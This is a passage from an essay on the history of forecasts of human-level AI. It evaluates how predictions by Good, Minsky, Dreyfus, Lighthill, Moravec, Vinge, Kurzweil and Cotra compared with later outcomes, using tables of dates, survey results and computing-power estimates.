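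Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained his reasoning for the second date. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only the last million, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby's brain would take mostly more money and parts, and a "baby Newton" would take only slightly more. People could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a better one. Good estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars (about $500 million), give or take a factor of ten, and justified the figure by counting the neurons in the cortex and their connections. He called 1978 a guess and gave no such calculation for it. He also warned that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it.

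Good soon became more cautious. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he allowed until the end of the century for a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he had drafted that paper by April 1963, so he changed his forecast within about a year of guessing 1978. In 1970 he moved his central date to 1994, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

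By the end of 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, but no machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. All three later dates were too early. The 1959 forecast is harder to score, because today's language models could pass for a useful artificial brain. Even if they count, they arrived more than 30 years after the end of Good's range. His ranges also suggest that he was overconfident, at least in 1970, when he allowed only ten years either way for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

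Good predicted the method much better than the date. In 1962 he suspected that programming techniques alone might not be enough. He thought the solution might be a machine with random-looking networks and many parts working in parallel, which people would train as they would a child, by demonstration and reinforcement. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading systems are large neural networks that learn from examples and reinforcement.

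### Minsky and the quotation in Life

Minsky made his clearest dated prediction in 1967. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, which gives 1992 to 1997. In 1997 a machine could beat the world chess champion, but none could follow a children's story or recognize most household objects in a photograph. By 2026 general-purpose models could write programs, prove hard theorems, hold a conversation and describe pictures. The prediction came true about 30 years late if those abilities are enough, but it has still not come true if a machine must also learn and act on its own as reliably as a person in every field. Minsky had been more cautious in 1961, when he wrote at age 33 that machines "may surpass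 us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016, before they had.

A far bolder and more often quoted prediction appeared in Life magazine in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach, Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to teach itself. Darrach added that other researchers thought the timetable too optimistic and commonly asked for 15 years instead.

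There are good reasons to distrust this quotation. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In a later interview he called it "made up". Bertram Raphael, who helped run the Shakey project and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach described seeing the robot roll down the hall from office to office, but the team was changing computers at the time and never gave him a demonstration.

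The article's other mistakes are easier to check. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but it could barely get along a straight corridor. His report that researchers commonly asked for 15 years also fits poorly with a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% of them expected machines at the level of an adult human within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

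Minsky's later account is imperfect evidence. He recalled that at the time he shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. But Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981, by which time the early optimism had already failed. Minsky and Papert's December 1970 proposal to ARPA, written within weeks of the Life article, is better evidence. In it they conceded that none of their systems could analyze a cluttered desk, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of human-level intelligence by 1978. Minsky was an optimist, as his three-year milestones of 1973 show, but the Life quotation should not count as one of his forecasts.

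### Why they expected quick progress

The optimism started from programs that worked. The Logic Theorist, which Newell, Simon and Shaw had running by 1956, worked backward from the statement to be proved, searching for axioms or earlier theorems that would yield it in one step. If it found none, it looked for simpler statements from which the first would follow, and tried to prove those. It used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to pick promising lines of proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

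In 1957 Simon cited other successes. A program by Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and other programs designed small electric motors or played a fair game of checkers. He warned his audience that examples were "still very few". Good was struck by a machine proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compared the triangle with its mirror image, without drawing any extra lines, and he thought the programmers might not have come up with it. The Greek mathematician Pappus had used the same proof about sixteen centuries earlier.

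All of this work involved small, exactly defined problems, and the founders assumed that the methods would carry over to large and messy ones. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) reports that after the first programs, Newell concentrated increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept them from becoming a general theory of the mind. He was still working on this problem when he published his last book in 1990.

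Their choice of problems also reflected a belief about what intelligence is. Since Aristotle, people had admired reasoning as the glory of the human mind, and *Allen Newell*, in *This Could Be Important*, recalls that the early programs seemed to confirm that view. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who knew many of the founders, as saying that some of them believed anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". On that assumption, a computer chess champion by 1967 would have made a general intelligence soon afterward quite plausible. The assumption's obvious weakness, which Feigenbaum and McCorduck also mention, is that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at everything else. Deep Blue, which could not even play checkers, later showed that the same was true of machines.

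Some researchers also expected to learn fairly soon how people think and then copy it. They underestimated the limits of introspection, which Minsky and Papert later pointed out in their work on vision.

### More cautious voices

These predictions are famous partly because they were bold. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would progress, and people who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists at length from 1965, but some of the people closest to the field had doubts before then.

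Shannon's caution is the most striking, because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal. At a panel in 1961 he said that attempts to simulate thought had met with only "qualified success". Computers did long calculations easily but struggled with pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suspected that these might need a new type of machine, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. In 1963 he expected the next ten or twenty years to bring remarkable advances from heuristic programs, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

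Shannon was cautious, but he thought prophecies about technology were more often too conservative than too bold. His reasons were that people extend the past in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially, and that nobody can foresee sudden breakthroughs.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, was more skeptical than Shannon. At the same panel, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Minsky said that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might conceivably be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, although he doubted it. He was more willing to bet that the machine could read print faster than people. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A 2015 smartphone did arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Some of the press was cautious too. In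 the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man*, Burck (1964) stressed the "colossal job that remains to be done".

In his 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who soon afterward directed ARPA's funding of computer research, predicted that people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider took that as leaving five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he was cautious about when AI would arrive and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The study group was right that it would not happen before 1980, and people and computers have worked in roughly the way Licklider described for more than half a century.

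## Critics, funding cuts and the Fifth Generation project, 1965 to 1992

While AI's founders waited for their predictions to come true, a few critics examined the field's programs and concluded that progress had stalled. They were largely right about the methods of their day. Some also predicted that computers would never do certain things, a kind of forecast that can err only by underestimating what computers will eventually do.

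### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He began by reviewing AI's record so far. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, but in October 1960 the program he wrote with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter had written in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, which had not happened. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting a usable system. In each field, researchers had solved the easy problems quickly and then got stuck on the harder ones.

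Dreyfus argued that progress had stalled because programs got lost in huge searches that people avoid. Simon had quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud, noticed an undefended rook before working through possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player could not have checked every piece in turn, because people consider so few positions per move. He believed that cues from all over the board had steered the player's attention while staying at the edge of awareness, which he called fringe consciousness.

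People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned logical proofs by ignoring minor changes, such as swapping the order of two symbols. But the programmers themselves had sorted its twelve operations into eight that mattered and four that didn't, and Dreyfus considered this sorting the intelligent part. Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and listeners make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

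AI researchers could answer that people do search, but unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that one can calculate step by step how a chemical solution reaches equilibrium, although the solution takes no such steps. Likewise, he argued, a program that reproduces a person's answers doesn't show that the person followed a program. He also asked why a player with a fast and accurate unconscious search would switch to counting moves slowly and consciously.

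Up to this point he had argued only against confidence, and he admitted that he had set no limit on what clever programming might achieve. He then argued that there was a limit, because digital computers need information in separate, unambiguous pieces and everyday life doesn't supply it that way. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the race may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A program can't finish checking every fact that might matter, but if it excludes some in advance, it will sometimes miss the decisive one. A program for picking out the relevant facts would need another program to guide it, and so on without end.

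Dreyfus therefore divided intelligent activity into four kinds, with a different outlook for each.

| Kind of activity | His examples | What he expected from digital computers | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-for-word translation | Success | Solved long ago |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Success | Solved long ago |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | Success to a small extent | Beats everyone at chess and Go, and has proved famous conjectures |
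| Non-formal | Riddles, ordinary language, distorted patterns, ill-defined problems | No success | Translates, converses and recognizes everyday objects, with some errors |

Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules and search would not get far with language and everyday vision. Chess is a counterexample, since Deep Blue won by searching with heuristics, though much faster than he had thought useful. Richard Greenblatt's program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, although Dreyfus had written only that no program yet played amateur chess.

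Dreyfus was wrong that machines able to do non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", since today's language models do such tasks on digital computers. Muehlhauser defends him by pointing out that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with 1960s methods. This reading makes his claim much easier to defend, because he agreed with Shannon that a suitable machine might have to spread each function over many components, as a neural network roughly does. But he also dismissed simulating the brain on a digital computer as impossible in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. Engineers got around this by letting networks learn their own connections from examples, without copying the brain.

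Papert replied at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objecting that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Papert was right about that, but Dreyfus better predicted what the programs of the 1960s would lead to. Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's work "very prescient" in 2014, and Muehlhauser reached a similar verdict in 2016. Both judged him before language models, when computers still seemed fairly unlikely to master ordinary language. Dreyfus gave no dates or probabilities, so his forecasts can't be given a Brier score. He was right if he meant that ordinary language would be beyond computers for a few decades, but wrong if he meant that it always would be.

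### The ALPAC report on translation

Dreyfus took one of his best examples from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The example is a short story in which a boy called John finds his toy box, and it includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that this pen is a playpen, which requires knowing the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, and he thought that giving a machine all such knowledge was a fantasy.

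Language models now routinely get this sentence right. They learned the relevant facts from enormous amounts of text, so nobody had to compile them in an encyclopedia for machines. Bar-Hillel partly foresaw this, since he also wrote that machines would never translate well consistently unless they could learn. But even he could be too optimistic. In 1959 he passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile print reader was five years away, and six years later Dreyfus reported that none was in sight.

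In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed machine translation. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had asked how long he would have to wait for Minsky's bets to pay off. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government then canceled all its funding for machine translation.

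That judgment was about the time of the report and the near future, and it was correct. It set no lasting limit, and anyone who took it as a reason to abandon the subject for good was mistaken. In 2016, fifty years after the report, Google began moving its translation service to neural networks trained on existing translations. In 2026, machines routinely translate general scientific text.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

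Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

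Lighthill approved of work that automated particular tasks and work that used computers to study the brain. He thought both had achieved something, though less than their practitioners had hoped. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect them, which he called "building robots" and which included general problem solving and chess. He named the combinatorial explosion as the main general cause of disappointment.

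Suppose that a robot can choose among ten actions at every step. There are 10 × 10 = 100 plans with two steps and 1,000 with three. In general, with *n* choices at each of *r* steps, the number of plans is

*n* × *n* × ... × *n* = *nʳ*.

The table shows how long a computer would take to check every plan at a million plans a second. It also shows the effect of a heuristic that discards eight of the ten actions at each step.

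| Steps | Plans with 10 choices | Time | Plans with 2 choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 64 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days | 4,096 | 0.004 seconds |
| 18 | 1 quintillion | 32,000 years | 262,144 | 0.26 seconds |

Three more steps multiply the number of possible plans by a thousand, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. The heuristic helps far more, but it may discard the best plan.

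Sometimes one piece of knowledge removes the need to search. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, gives the example of covering a checkerboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been cut off. A program could spend a very long time trying to arrange 31 dominoes on the remaining 62 squares. But opposite corners have the same color, so the board has 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one of each, so dominoes can't cover the board, however large it is. Michie added that no program could yet come up with such insights for itself.

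Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked but thought the credit belonged to the people who supplied them. Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would go. John McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to study problem solving in its own right, whether a person or a machine does it.

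Lighthill did well as a forecaster. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He sided with the view that no highly general system that could learn and use a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. He also refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his forecast had an end date, unlike Dreyfus's. He did less well on handwriting recognition, which he said appeared "completely out of reach". Banks were using machines to read handwritten amounts on checks by the 1990s, within the 25 years he was trying to foresee.

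But Lighthill also implied forecasts that he did not date. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could discuss blocks on an imaginary table in English, and Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to oppose "violently" any extension to a much wider range of subjects. By 2026 language models could discuss almost anything. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 pieces, but it never lists them. It scores the 50,000 candidates for the next piece, using what it has learned from text about which are likely, then picks one and repeats. The whole reply takes only five million scores. Training also proceeds by many small corrections rather than by trying every possible setting of the network. The explosion is still an obstacle to exhaustive search, but it did not limit machines that learn which options are likely.

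McCarthy judged computer chess less accurately than Lighthill, who reported that the best programs played like experienced amateurs. McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would beat David Levy, a Scottish international master, by 1978, but Levy beat the best program that year. A program first defeated Levy in a match in 1989, about eleven years after McCarthy's deadline.

### What researchers expected in 1972

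The 1972 survey that fits poorly with Life magazine's account comes from the same article by Michie. It is the earliest known survey of expert opinion on human-level AI, and its 67 respondents worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie printed the results only as a graph, but Muehlhauser gives percentages from a table that other researchers published the same year.

| Answer | Share | Dates implied | Result by the end of 2026 |
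|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 | Too early |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 | Not wrong so far |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

These answers suggest that not everyone in the field expected quick success. Barely a quarter of the respondents thought 20 years would be enough, the figure Simon had given in 1960 for machines able to do any human work. Most were still too optimistic, since 59% chose one of the two ranges that have now run out.

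The poll is limited evidence. It came after several years of disappointments, so it doesn't show what the same people would have answered in 1960. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about how the poll worked, and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. AI Impacts also says almost all the participants expected a wait of more than 20 years, which doesn't fit the 27% in the table. Perhaps many people chose 20 years, which can be counted either way.

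McCarthy gave the widest range, saying in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years" and needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He had told Michie much the same in a letter of April 1972, which makes Minsky's later claim to have shared such a view somewhat more believable.

McCarthy's range reflected how little anyone knew, but it is almost impossible to score because it runs from 1982 to 2477 and he didn't say which part was most likely. If he considered each year equally likely, his even-odds date was about 2230. If he considered each doubling of the wait equally likely, which suits a range of five to 500 years better, it was 2027.

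### Expert systems

Lighthill had observed that programs succeeded when they contained a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from measurements. DENDRAL used a mass spectrum and its knowledge of chemistry to reduce the 11,428,365 possible structures of one compound to 22,366, and a further measurement left only one. According to Michie, DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compounds.

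In the 1980s companies built a business on this approach. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The resulting program, called an expert system, compared the rules with the facts of a case, added the conclusions of the matching rules to those facts, and repeated this until it reached an answer. It could explain its answer by listing the rules it had used, but it contained no knowledge beyond its rules.

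Some of these systems saved companies money. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont had 100 systems in use and was saving about $10 million a year. The whole AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to the textbook from which Muehlhauser takes these figures.

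### The Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers. Its planners wanted machines that would draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people through ordinary language, speech and pictures. The machines were to reason by formal logic, using many processors at once, and make between 100 million and a billion inferences a second.

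By 1992 the project had built several parallel computers, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and programming languages for them. The computers roughly reached the lower end of the speed target, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand everyday scenes. Industry had little use for them. Ordinary computers had become fast and cheap, and most customers didn't want to rewrite their software for unusual machines. The Japanese government eventually offered the project's software to anyone for free.

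The plan predicted computers that people could talk to, but it was about 30 years too early. Its planners were right that parallel hardware would matter, since today's AI depends on it, but they used it for logic rather than learning. The plan still had a large effect abroad. Fear of Japanese competition helped start a research consortium in the United States, and Britain restored much of its support for AI through a national computing program named after its chairman, John Alvey.

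### Was the boom about general intelligence?

At a panel discussion in 1984, senior researchers worried about the growing excitement and reminded colleagues of the field's earlier failed predictions. The moderator, Drew McDermott, feared that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster". He called the disaster an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall after expectations are disappointed. He was urging people to prevent it and gave no date or probability, but it began within a few years. Companies found that large sets of rules were expensive to maintain, and cheap workstations ruined the market for computers built specially for AI programs.

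Muehlhauser concludes that the boom was mainly about useful, narrow programs, which is a reason not to count it as another failed forecast of human-level AI. The savings at DuPont and Digital Equipment support his conclusion, as does the business press of the time. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work. In 1984 the magazine reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

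Published dates for human-level AI were also rare. A collection of past forecasts contains only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collection may have missed forecasts from outside its compilers' circles, as Muehlhauser acknowledges, which weakens this evidence. The Fifth Generation project also fits his conclusion less well, since its planners did promise something like general conversation and reasoning. Even so, most of the money went to programs for particular jobs. The failed forecast was mainly about how many such jobs there were and how cheaply the programs could do them.

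### Why funders cut their support

Failed forecasts contributed to the cuts in machine translation. Researchers had promised a specific product, the government had paid for it, and ALPAC could compare the promise with the results. The promises set the standard for failure, although the product's poor quality would probably have ended the funding anyway.

In Britain, failed forecasts were less closely tied to the funding cuts. Lighthill explicitly used the failure of past predictions as a reason to doubt new ones, and Sutherland answered that the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. But Lighthill's main complaint was that general methods had not worked, and he would have made it even if nobody had predicted anything. Cost also mattered because the Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer. After the report, the British research establishment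 lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and according to one history the government ended support at all but two universities.

Other causes of the funding cuts had little to do with forecast dates. A law called the Mansfield Amendment pushed the US Defense Department's research agency toward projects with a military purpose, which hurt basic research of many kinds. Funding for neural networks nearly vanished after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published mathematical proofs of what simple networks could not do. The proofs were correct but did not apply to the larger, layered networks that later succeeded.

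The decline did not affect the whole field at once. Muehlhauser found that some histories date the first AI winter from about 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson described 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, remembered explosive growth there and noticed only a few years later that the methods weren't working on larger problems. McCarthy accepted some of the blame on behalf of his colleagues. He wrote that the inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that turned out to be wrong, and that it would be a relief to everyone else if they expressed their hopes more cautiously.

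## Dates worked out from computing power, 1988 to 2022

John McCarthy thought that AI needed new ideas more than better machines, and that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence. His student Hans Moravec disagreed. In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to give a robot stereoscopic vision, and he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for that. If hardware was the obstacle, anyone could estimate how long it would last by estimating how much computing the brain does, extending the trend in the power or price of computers, and finding the year in which the two meet.

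### From the retina to a year

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because vision programs already did similar work. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

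1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov, and its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that Moravec's estimate was not absurd.

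By 1998 an individual AI program typically had about 500 million instructions per second to work with. It needed 200,000 times as much, which is 17.6 doublings, so the date is

1998 + 17.6 × (doubling time in years).

Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table applies each rate to his estimate, and to estimates ten times lower and ten times higher.

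| Brain estimate (instructions per second) | Doublings needed | 12-month doubling | 18-month doubling | 24-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 14.3 | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁴ | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁵ | 20.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |

A tenfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the hardware date by 3.3 doublings, or between 3.3 and 6.6 years, so even a bad estimate seems to have little effect on it. The table's dates apply to human-level AI only if the right programs arrive at about the same time as the hardware.

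Estimates of the brain's computing power could also differ by much more than a factor of ten. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand, while another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. Those two figures differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings, which would take about 35 years at an 18-month doubling time.

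### What became of Moravec's dates

Moravec made forecasts of this kind for 25 years, raising his estimate of the brain twice.

| Made in | Brain estimate | Forecast | Result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Enough computing power in about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo program | Nobody made the effort |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Enough power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Right: a $6 million machine had it by 2004 |
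| 1988 | 10¹³ | Enough power in a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Right, and early |
| 1991 | 10¹³ | General-purpose robots for factories and homes, 2000 to 2010 | Too early |
| 1991 | 10¹³ | Robots with most human abilities, 2030 to 2040 | Not yet due |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Enough power in home computers before 2030 | Nearly reached by 2022 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card for home computers could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, close to his 1998 target with more than seven years to spare. In *Mind Children* he predicted the supercomputer for 2010 and expected machines to equal people about 40 years after the book, around 2028. Critics sometimes mistake the 2010 date for his forecast of human-level AI.

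Moravec's forecasts about robots are a better test of whether ability follows from hardware. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected the first generation to clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals and tune up cars, using computers that did a billion operations per second. High-end desktop machines reached that speed on schedule, around 1999, but no robot could do those jobs by 2010. In the later *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots to begin rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

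Moravec was more successful in explaining why AI had disappointed people. General computer power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but laboratories bought cheaper machines and more groups shared the money. The power available to a typical AI program therefore stayed at about a million instructions per second, barely that of an insect on his scale. He told skeptics that the field had made little progress for thirty of its first fifty years and would move much faster once programs had more power. The neural networks of the 2010s and 2020s support his prediction.

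Moravec's main economic assumption was wrong. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial person when human beings were plentiful and cheap, so he expected AI to wait until a "brain" cost about $1,000. Yet in the same paper he described a program being trained once on large computers and then copied by the manufacturer into many robots. AI companies now do much the same with language models, and they spend far more than $20 million on training because they can sell the use of every copy.

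### Vinge's range

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the hardware trend without doing a detailed calculation. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

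The thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence, although AI has since beaten the best mathematicians at some famous problems. Vinge's range has four years left and is hard to score because he didn't say how surprised he would be, but he was right not to expect such a machine before 2005. He also saw that the method left out the difficulty of writing the software. He thought this would probably take many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

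### Kurzweil's scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) he extrapolated the progress of chess programs and expected one to beat the world champion by the end of the decade, which Deep Blue did in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this around 2020, and later changed the date to 2023. The $1,600 graphics card of 2022 was still about 250 times slower in ordinary arithmetic, so his hardware forecast was too early.

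Kurzweil allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he expected researchers to develop largely by studying the brain in detail. That led to his best-known date, 2029, for machines that could pass as human in conversation. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he also predicted in the book that the singularity, a runaway acceleration of progress, would come in 2045.

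His 1999 book also contained many predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he graded 147 of them himself. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong, and so claimed that 86% were right. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organized an independent check. He divided the text into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers grade them. They rated only about 42% true or weakly true, and a similar share false or weakly false. One clearly wrong prediction was that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged most of them false.

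A success rate of about two in five is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but it is half of what Kurzweil claimed. The volunteers also had to interpret vague wording, so neither figure is exact. Many of the predictions were about devices and how people would use them, so their accuracy is weak evidence about a date for human-level AI.

Kurzweil's 2029 date looked eccentric to most researchers in 1999 but no longer does. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power centered on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected general AI within one to four years. That puts Kurzweil's date on the early side of the usual range, and 18 years before the median in the largest survey of researchers. Kurzweil was predicting when a computer would pass as human in conversation, which is a much easier test than the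 survey's test of doing every job better and more cheaply, though people often treat the two dates as rivals. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict version of the conversation test by 2029.

### The biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. Training a neural network, which means adjusting its settings over an enormous number of examples, takes more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when somebody could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model. She defined this as a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra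 described that change as economic growth becoming about ten times faster.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that her conclusions did not represent the foundation's institutional view. They were still influential because the foundation was the largest funder of work on AI risk. Cotra could not find out directly how much training a transformative model would need, so she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors. She measured each in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and assumed the methods of 2020.

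| Anchor | What it assumes training would take | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many settings as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
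| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

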